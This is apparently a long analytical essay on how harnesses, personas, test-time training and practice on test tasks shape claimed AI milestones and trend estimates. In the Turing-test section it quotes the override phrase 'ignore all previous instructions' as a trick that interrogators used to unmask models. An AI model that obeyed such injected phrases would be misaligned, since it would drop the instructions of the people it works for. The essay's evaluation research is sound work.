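Google DeepMind (2024) entered that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof worked on the others by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, while the students had nine hours in all.

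AlphaProof used much of that time to train. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, it had already trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. For the hardest olympiad problems, it also generated millions of variants of each problem and learned from those. With this test-time training, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one in the competition.

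In the online thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. He thought the students would also have solved far more with three days, though he added that the result was far ahead of any earlier system. He was right to question the medal, but only five students solved the hardest problem, and it isn't obvious how many of the others would have solved it in three days.

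A year later, Google and OpenAI reached 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, with general language models. The models read the official problems and wrote ordinary English proofs within the contest time. Google DeepMind (2025) had the olympiad's own coordinators mark its solutions. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Google said it had given its model a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. This seems fair to students, who also prepare with past solutions and coaches, but it means Google's model had some preparation for this kind of contest.

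The models' gold medals were partly due to luck in which problems were on the exam. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* rated the fourth and fifth problems as straightforward and the sixth as very hard, and neither company's model solved the sixth. If the exam had included two very hard problems, both models could have won silver instead.

Neither model was available to the public. The leading public models scored slightly under 40 per cent on the same problems in *MathArena* (2025), which was not enough for bronze, even though each could write 32 solutions to a problem and choose its best. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then got gold-level results from public models by changing only the harness. It works like this:

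1. The model writes a solution, following a prompt that stresses rigour and tells it to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. The model reviews and improves its own work.
3. A second prompt makes the same model act as a marker, which lists critical errors and gaps in the argument without fixing them.
4. The model corrects the solution using this list, or rewrites a passage that the marker misunderstood.
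5. The marking and correcting repeat until the solution passes five checks in a row, or the harness gives up on it.

| Model | Best of 32 solutions | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

None of the three had tools or web search. Huang and Yang noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt, so part of what the harness provided was more reasoning tokens. They ran the whole procedure "some number of times" on each problem without giving the number, so the comparison with 32 solutions may not be at equal computation. MathArena's own test of the harness on a later university contest is better evidence. The harness raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7 to 94.5 per cent, or from 92nd place to third among 434 human participants.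 It contained no mathematics from either contest, so it seems to have revealed an ability that the usual procedure had missed.

In 2026 general models solved every problem at the maths Olympiad. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored 42 out of 42 with dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family. Huawei also reported a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) gives RedNote's description of the official conditions: companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a set period and could not help their models, and the organisers marked the solutions. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

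Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the same problems outside the official process, with no harness and no tools. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a panel of three other models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks. One solution ran past the limit of 256,000 tokens and had to be redone at lower effort, a second chance that a student would not get. Most of the objections in Tao's analogy still don't apply to this result, because picking the best attempt could not have raised the score when all were judged correct, and the model's training data ended two months before the contest.

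### Playing a person

In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes, with undergraduates and with paid online participants from a site called Prolific. They counted how often the interrogator picked the machine as the human:

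| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% | 23% |

The persona was a page of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. It doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Its score of 42 per cent on Prolific was not significantly below half, but 76 games are too few to show that people couldn't tell it from a human.

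Even the version without a persona had considerable help. In its prompt, the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and should try to pass as human. They also included the human participants' instructions, a description of the chat window, and news from after the model's training. For the undergraduates' games, they added the psychology courses on offer at the time. The human participants already knew such things, so the researchers were trying to give the model the same background knowledge.

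It is hard to say what equal treatment would mean for the persona. A human witness needs no coaching to seem human, but a commercial model is trained to act like a helpful assistant, and someone has to tell it to stop. The persona contained no ready-made conversation, so the model had to produce its own replies. But Jones and Bergen had chosen the best of the five prompts and seven models they tried in a pilot study, so their knowledge of what fools people also contributed to the 73 per cent.

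The interrogators were allowed little adaptation to the task. They had no training, and in 61 per cent of games they made small talk. Those who said something strange, or used a known trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were right most often. If every interrogator had practised these methods beforehand, the models would probably have done worse. The result shows that GPT-4.5 could pass for human in a short chat with ordinary people, provided it had been told what kind of person to imitate.

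### Pokémon

*Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, two nearly identical games from the 1990s, have no formal human baseline. The informal standard is that children finish them. A small neural network trained with reinforcement learning finished *Red* in February 2025, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, but people were more interested in whether a general language model could do it.

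Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* in May 2025, while Anthropic's Claude was still struggling on a public livestream. Many viewers took this as a victory for Gemini, but Gemini's harness kept a map, showed the model which squares it could walk on, and included helper agents with ready-made instructions for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. David Hershey of Anthropic, who built Claude's harness, had deliberately kept his simple. He thought it would be "trivial" to build a better program that beat the game with Claude somewhere inside it. *Research Notes* describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Hershey's basic harness, and stresses how much a harness makes up for weak long-term memory and planning.

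Gemini's developer responded to the criticism by removing aids one by one. By about March 2026, Gemini had finished *Blue* with a harness comparable to Claude's, although it could still write its own route-finding programs. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Red* two months later, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*.

The Claude runs show how hard it is to separate the model's effect from the harness's, even with one developer and one game. Opus 4.5 needed about 50,000 steps to get through an office building, mainly because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps but stayed there for months because it didn't recognise the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for saving screenshots. The model recognised the switches without zooming in, so better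 vision probably mattered more than the zoom tool.

But Hershey also let Opus 4.7 queue more button presses in one step. He had removed some help too, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play. Nobody tested Opus 4.6 with the new harness, so it's unknown whether it would also have finished.

The changes also make step counts a poor measure of progress. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 finished in 6,470 steps and o3 in 18,184, and its headline says Claude and Gemini "aren't even close". A step may be a single button press in one harness and a long walk in another, so these numbers can't be compared with Claude's.

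Anthropic then announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had completed *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only vision. The company did not publish the number of steps or attempts, the cost, or the code for what it called a minimal harness. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* lists these omissions and reports reproducing the run with a home-made harness. The reported replication makes the claim more credible, but Anthropic's own run still cannot be checked.

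Even after every simplification, the models still had help from walkthroughs of these games in their pre-training data. The first Gemini run got past a town where an early Claude had got stuck, because Gemini recalled that the way out was behind a tree on the east side. Later Claude models recalled where important items were. They still had to solve the individual puzzles, so a fair human comparison would be a child who had once read a guidebook and forgotten most of the details.

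### Forecasts with an allowance in the small print

People who bet on AI milestones have to write down in advance what will count, and some have written in an allowance. The best-known example is a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about when the first "weakly general" AI will become publicly known. A single system must meet four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize.
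- It scores at least 90 per cent on a hard set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, such as WinoGrande.
- It scores at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, but any amount of other mathematics.
- It explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

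The question also requires the system to be unified, so that a developer can't bundle four specialised programs together.

The SAT condition now has a very different effect from the one probably intended. GPT-4 scored well above the required mark in 2023, but a model trained on much of the public internet has almost certainly had more than ten SAT exams in its training data, though outsiders can't check. Read strictly, the condition therefore excludes nearly every large language model, however good it is at mathematics, although a lenient reader would say that AI met it in 2023.

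Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the bet's four conditions met, with only the Atari game left. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with pronouns and GPT-4 with the SAT. The bet's terms are stricter than his count. The Turing result depended on the persona prompt and on five-minute chats, and GPT-3 scored only 77.7 per cent on WinoGrande with demonstrations. He also credited three different models, although a later one could probably meet all three conditions.

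The Atari condition shows the effect of an allowance most clearly. By 2019 an agent called Go-Explore, built by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, could finish the game's first level, which contains the 24 rooms, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play. AI had therefore met the condition by 2019 if the time limit is ignored, though Mollick still counted the full condition as unmet in 2026. The Metaculus question *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows just 30 minutes. None of these limits clearly covers what a model has read about the game beforehand, so a language model that remembered a walkthrough might satisfy them without learning much from play.

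Forecasters could profit by reading the terms closely. When *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened on Manifold, the community on Metaculus, a rival site, expected the milestone on 18 October 2025. One trader bet against it, citing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. The date passed with the Atari condition unmet.

A limit on spending can matter as much as a limit on practice. Metaculus' *When will AI pass Chollet’s ARC* (2024) asked when an AI would score at least 85 per cent on the ARC puzzles, and resolved on 20 December 2024, the day of OpenAI's expensive o3 result. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* asked about the same percentage but limited spending to roughly $10,000, and resolved "no" for the start of 2025. On the public puzzles, o3 had scored 82.8 per cent for under $7,000 and 91.5 per cent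 in a far more expensive run, so the spending limit probably decided the answer.

### How long does the help matter?

A common view of these milestones is that AI first succeeds with heavy adaptation, and general models then catch up without it. The dates mostly fit:

| Milestone | Success with more help | Success with less help | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU expert estimate | Gemini Ultra with 32 answers, December 2023 | o1 with one answer, September 2024 | 9 months |
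| Olympiad medal | Specialised systems with up to three days, July 2024 | General models in contest time, July 2025 | 12 months |
| Olympiad gold with a released model | Huang and Yang's harness, 2025 | Opus 5 without a harness, July 2026 | About a year |
| Finishing Pokémon | Gemini with many aids, May 2025 | Gemini with few aids, March 2026; Fable 5 by vision alone, June 2026 | 10 to 13 months |
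| *Montezuma's Revenge*, 24 rooms | Go-Explore with unlimited play, 2019 | Under 100 hours of play: not by February 2026 | At least 7 years |
| SuperGLUE human baseline | Fine-tuned DeBERTa, January 2021 | No clear date | Unknown |
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 with persona, March 2025 | Mixed results without a persona | Open |

A looser rule permits everything a stricter one does, so success under the looser rule can come later only if nobody tries. The lag between the two successes is therefore more informative than their order. In four of these cases it was about a year, but Olympiads are annual, so where the recorded lag is 12 months, the true lag could have been much shorter. These cases are also famous successes, and a list that included tasks where general models never caught up would have a longer average lag.

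Specialised systems did not always match people before general models did. General models were the first to reach a gold-medal score at the olympiad. In 2025, ByteDance's specialised system, which wrote its proofs in Lean, earned an official silver with 30 points, while general models from Google and OpenAI scored 35. On the children's puzzles, heavy training never produced success on a new puzzle, so there was no specialised result for general models to match.

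Models tested "without adaptation" may also have been trained on the test task, which could explain part of the improvement since 2024. Some readers wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon after the publicity. Others replied that the company would have done so sooner, and that the gains looked like those of earlier models. Olympiad problems, by contrast, are new every year, so training can prepare a model for the style of question but not give it the answers.

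The length of the lag seems to depend on the kind of help. Longer reasoning, checking one's own work and keeping better notes are useful for almost any task, so developers had good reason to build them into their next models, and did so within about a year. Go-Explore's help was a vast amount of practice at one game, which is of little use for anything else.

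## Do abilities appear suddenly, and is progress as fast as it looks?

Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* with many aids about ten months before it finished it with few. Someone who followed only the attempts with few aids would have seen many failures and then a sudden success. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many apparent jumps in AI ability come from the choice of test and the help it allows. The same choices affect estimates of how fast AI is improving.

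### The claim that abilities emerge

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models failed at a task and larger ones succeeded. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. They measured size mainly by pre-training compute in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations).

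In many of these cases, the models saw a few demonstrations before answering. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² FLOPs). On MMLU, the 57-subject exam, models with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much did clearly better.

A model's failure at a task could mislead researchers about what a similar model could do with more training compute. GPT-3 did no better than chance on SuperGLUE's test about word meanings, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and about eight times the training compute, beat chance. The claim that abilities appear suddenly attracted so much attention partly because, if harmless abilities can appear without warning,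 dangerous ones might too.

Wei and colleagues accepted that an ability does not always appear at the same model size, and the examples they list suggest that the size depends on how much adaptation is allowed. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers from demonstrations. In another experiment, fine-tuning models to write out their working began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, with about 3,500 times less training compute. The two experiments used different models and criteria for success, so this ratio is very rough.

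### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has five steps and the marker gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.5, and the steps are independent, its chance of credit is 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent. If the probability per step rises to 0.9, that chance rises to 59 per cent.

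| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but its score rises slowly at first and then steeply. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. With 30 questions, a model that has a 3 per cent chance on each will get every one wrong about 39 per cent of the time, and a researcher might conclude that it has no ability.

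Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on four versions of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability seemed to jump under all-or-nothing scoring, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the original scoring. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the jumps researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, came from two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other checking only whether the model's top choice was right. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by picking a harsh enough score.

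This is convincing for arithmetic. The jump in usefulness is still real, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to most people, but someone who tracks the accuracy of individual digits can anticipate the jump.

But Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence, and MMLU is a good example of why. A model answers each question with a single letter, so errors can't build up over several steps. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that MMLU scores still rise sharply when models get partial credit for the probability they give to the right letter.

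### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues thought that differences in training on the test task might explain both the jump on MMLU and much of the recent progress. They tested 56 base models (models that have only been pre-trained) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In late 2023, developers began reporting practices that might prepare a model for benchmarks. Some added instructions and answers to the pre-training data, and others chose the data mixture that gave the best benchmark scores. The researchers therefore compared models from before and after November 2023.

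They used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. For each test they fitted this equation to the models' scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

- **A** is the model's accuracy.
- **C** is its pre-training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
- **c_e** is the point of emergence, on the same logarithmic scale as log C. Below this point the "max" term is zero, so extra compute makes no difference.
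- **α** is how quickly accuracy rises with log C above that point.
- **N** is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- **θ** is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute.
- **r** is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25 per cent on MMLU.

For example, suppose an older and a newer model each have ten times the compute at the point of emergence, and that a tenfold increase adds 20 points. On MMLU, the equation predicts 45 per cent for the older model, with 25 points for guessing and 20 for compute. For the newer model it adds θ, which was 7.3 points, and predicts 52.3 per cent. On GSM8K, θ was 19.1 points.

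The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data and tested them again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, as we would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

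They also recreated the gap by fine-tuning only the older models. The fine-tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K.

Changing the format of the questions had a similar effect. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a model has to pick the right ending to a passage. When the researchers scored models on which ending they assigned the highest probability, newer models led older ones by only 1.2 points. When the researchers labelled the same endings A to D and asked for a letter, the lead grew to 11.4 points. On MMLU, removing the lettered options cut the lead from about 7 points to 0.8. The newer models apparently knew little more than the older ones but were much better at answering multiple-choice questions. Leaked HellaSwag answers would be a poor explanation for the larger lead, because both formats used the same questions.

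Practice also lowered the compute at which abilities emerged. Older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs of training compute to start doing better than guessing on MMLU, roughly the amount used to train a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they needed 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a twenty-third as much, and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model was about large enough. On GSM8K, the threshold fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ after fine-tuning on 320,000 examples. With more practice, the flat stretch at the start of the graph gradually disappeared. For MMLU, a straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63 per cent of the variation in scores before practice and 95 per cent after it.

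Much of the jump on MMLU therefore seems to have come from the format. Small models are especially prone to choosing option A regardless of the question, which hides whatever they know. In Hu and Frank's experiments, too, incidental demands usually hurt the smallest models most.

### How far does the correction go?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice instead of trying to ban practice, which outsiders can't reliably detect. Their analogy is the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't forbid altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to prepare.

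The method works only if practice eventually stops helping, so that a model that has already had plenty gains nothing from more. The results on MMLU and GSM8K fit this assumption. The researchers also tried the fine-tuned models on five harder tests, without changing the practice material to suit them:

| Test | Newer models' lead before practice | Lead after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (like MMLU, with ten options) | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
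| GPQA (advanced science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The newer models' remaining leads on MMLU Pro and MATH were statistically significant. The practice may have been too different from these tests, since most of the practice questions had only four options. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. But the newer models may also have had advantages that practice couldn't remove.

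The comparison is at equal compute, so it leaves out the gains from using more compute. Accuracy still rose steadily with compute after the fine-tuning. The earlier practice also benefits anyone who uses a newer model without further training, because the model solves more word problems. But the correction removed most of the evidence that developers had learned to get more ability out of the same compute. By one measure, this kind of progress on MMLU was only a sixth as large after the correction.

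All 56 models date from June 2024 or earlier, before OpenAI released o1 and training on long reasoning became common, so the results may not hold for today's models.

### Forecasting an ability

If fine-tuning makes an ability appear in smaller models, it might give early warning of what larger models will do without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this idea into a forecasting method:

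1. Take a small model that only guesses at a task when given demonstrations, along with copies saved earlier in its training.
2. Fine-tune the copies on different amounts of data for the task.
3. For each amount of data, find how good a copy has to be before its score starts to rise. The measure of a copy's quality is its pre-training loss, or how badly it predicts the next token of text.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

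They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, using a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would start to improve. The forecasts were accurate on all four tests. They then left out the later copies to see how early the method could work. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked with models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On tests of common sense and grammar, it needed about half.

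A fourfold increase in compute gives a year's warning at most, since training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to an estimate cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). OpenAI has forecast abilities using models with a thousandth of the compute, but only abilities that the small models already showed to some degree.

Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a set of hard programming problems closer to the frontier of the time. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of them. The researchers predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released one that large, so nobody could check the prediction.

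The researchers don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up a change that more pre-training would have caused anyway. The forecasts can work in either case, but they need training examples for the task. The method may also be less useful for agents, which must combine many skills.

### Jumps that remain

The clearest jump that neither gentler scoring nor extra practice can remove comes from an artificial task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve at a given difficulty, however long it trains, unless it has enough layers (the successive stages in which it processes text). Ordinary tasks may have similar thresholds, but nobody has shown that these explain the jumps on benchmarks. On some tasks, a model can also make up for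 missing layers by writing out intermediate steps, so even this kind of threshold can depend on what the model is allowed to do.

Some jumps are real for a single model but disappear on average. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses experiments in which researchers trained the same model several times from different random starting points. Some copies learned the task well and others hardly at all, with few in between. The average over many copies rises gradually with model size. But a developer usually trains a very large model only once, so the result may still come as a surprise.

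One of the largest leaps of 2026 is harder to classify. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the same harness, but ARC Prize's squared scoring exaggerates the difference. If both models had finished every level and there were no cap on each level's score, these results would imply that Sol used about 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline and Astra about 1.3 times as many, less than a threefold improvement. However, Astra probably gained many of its points by finishing levels that Sol could not. It isn't known how much OpenAI had trained either model on similar games.

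### Measuring improvements in compute

To judge the overall pace of progress, researchers need a way to compare improvements on different tests. Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into extra training compute, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement, such as a tool or a better prompt.
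3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools, which took about 0.1 per cent as much compute as pre-training it. The model then beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and used about 20 times the training compute, on tests of maths, facts and dates. An unaided model would therefore have needed more than 20 times as much compute to do as well, so the compute-equivalent gain was over 20.

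The definition assumes that developers use their compute as efficiently as possible. By later standards, GPT-3 had too little training text for its size. A better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less compute than GPT-3 used, which would make the gain smaller.

The gain also varies widely between tasks. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT to follow instructions, and its gain was more than 3,900 on that task but zero on many language tests. Similarly, a calculator improves a model's arithmetic but not its writing, whereas more pre-training usually helps with nearly everything.

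Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. They suggest that safety rules should leave a margin for such improvements, because they are cheap and can arrive after a model's release.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this kind of estimate to calculate an overall pace. It estimates that effective pre-training compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. Including enhancements made after pre-training raises this to more than thirtyfold. Those enhancements would then multiply progress by about three each year and account for roughly a third of the doublings. The threefold estimate is probably too high if it counts gains on particular tasks as gains in general ability.

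### Time horizons

METR instead measures progress by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original version of its paper on software tasks, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the models, and finds the human completion time at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon may spend only a few minutes on a task that takes people an hour. It will also fail at some shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones.

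A small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete, which helps to explain why horizons can grow so fast. If any error ruins a task, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. A model that gets 99.5 per cent right has the same chance with about 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. This is only a rough approximation, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes.

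In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The choice of tasks affects these estimates. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

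ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times that METR used. METR had treated the average time of people who succeeded as exact, even on tasks that few people had tried. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

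The doubling time, however, always changed by less than 10 per cent. If the human times are all too short by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too short by that proportion too, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single figure, such as 27 hours. The pace could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Their times would make those tasks look too short, and horizons would be growing faster than measured.

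The trend mostly concerns software, and models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

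### Changing only the harness

A better harness could lengthen a model's time horizon without any change in the model. In 2026, several researchers tested how much the harness matters in programming by running the same model in different harnesses.

*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a Shandong University study that tested five models with three harnesses on nearly 500 programming tasks. The success rates of the most elaborate harness and the simplest were within five percentage points of each other, though the third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome on 13 per cent, but so did running the same harness again. The cost per task varied up to threefold between harnesses.

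*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief that a model does best in its own company's harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 per cent of 80 tasks with Anthropic's harness and 50 per cent with a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 per cent with OpenAI's harness and 54.4 per cent with the neutral one. With only 80 tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

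The averages may also combine opposite effects. Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on tasks in existing code and nearly 24 points ahead on contest problems. Arjmandi decided to separate the two kinds of task after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between three open-source harnesses. One harness used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

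These effects are small compared with ARC-AGI-3, where changing the harness moved Astra's score by at least 36 points. This is probably because the Standard harness there discards the model's reasoning, while an ordinary programming harness is designed to help the model. Current models have also been trained heavily to use tools, so they may manage well in a simple harness where a model from 2023 would have needed far more help. The studies therefore measure what a better harness adds now, and can't be used to estimate how much harnesses have contributed to progress since 2023.

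### Dividing up a rising score

A score may rise because general models are better, because developers have trained more on the test task, or because harnesses have improved. There may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Here is an invented example:

| | Simple harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% |
| New model | 60% | 70% |

The score rises from 20 to 70 per cent when both the model and the harness change. Changing the model first adds 40 points, and the harness then adds 10. Changing the harness first adds 30 points, and the model then adds 20. How much of the gain we attribute to each depends on the order, because the new model can already do some of what the old one needed the better harness to do.

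The effect of the harness is still the easiest to measure, because outsiders can run one model in several harnesses. The effect of training on the test task is harder to measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues managed it because they could fine-tune all their models. Outsiders usually can't fine-tune the best commercial models, and thousands of solved examples would be difficult to collect for software projects that take people several days.

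Since the choice between good harnesses makes little difference in programming, most of the recent growth in time horizons probably comes from better models. It is less clear how much of this is general improvement. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and many have answers that a program can check, so this kind of work is well suited to reinforcement learning. If practice on similar tasks explains part of the growth, models should do worse on tasks that need judgement, and they do. But they may also do worse because judgement is harder to learn or to score.

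The distinction matters less for programming than for MMLU, because a model that has practised writing software can write software for people, while skill at choosing between lettered options is of little use outside exams. So progress on well-defined programming tasks is probably about as fast as METR's trend suggests, but the trend is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

Researchers with access to a company's internal data could learn more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much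 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the faster pace would carry over to tasks unlike those in Anthropic's training.

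## How much adaptation should tests for dangerous capabilities allow?

A company that claims its model matches people has a reason to give the model plenty of help, so critics look for help that the people didn't get. The incentive reverses when a company tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, because a low score lets the company release the model with fewer safeguards. Critics then have to ask whether the testers gave the model enough help.

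Companies usually judge these results against a dangerous-capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it covers. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself once connected to laboratory equipment. The framework requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

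### Why a low score needs more scrutiny

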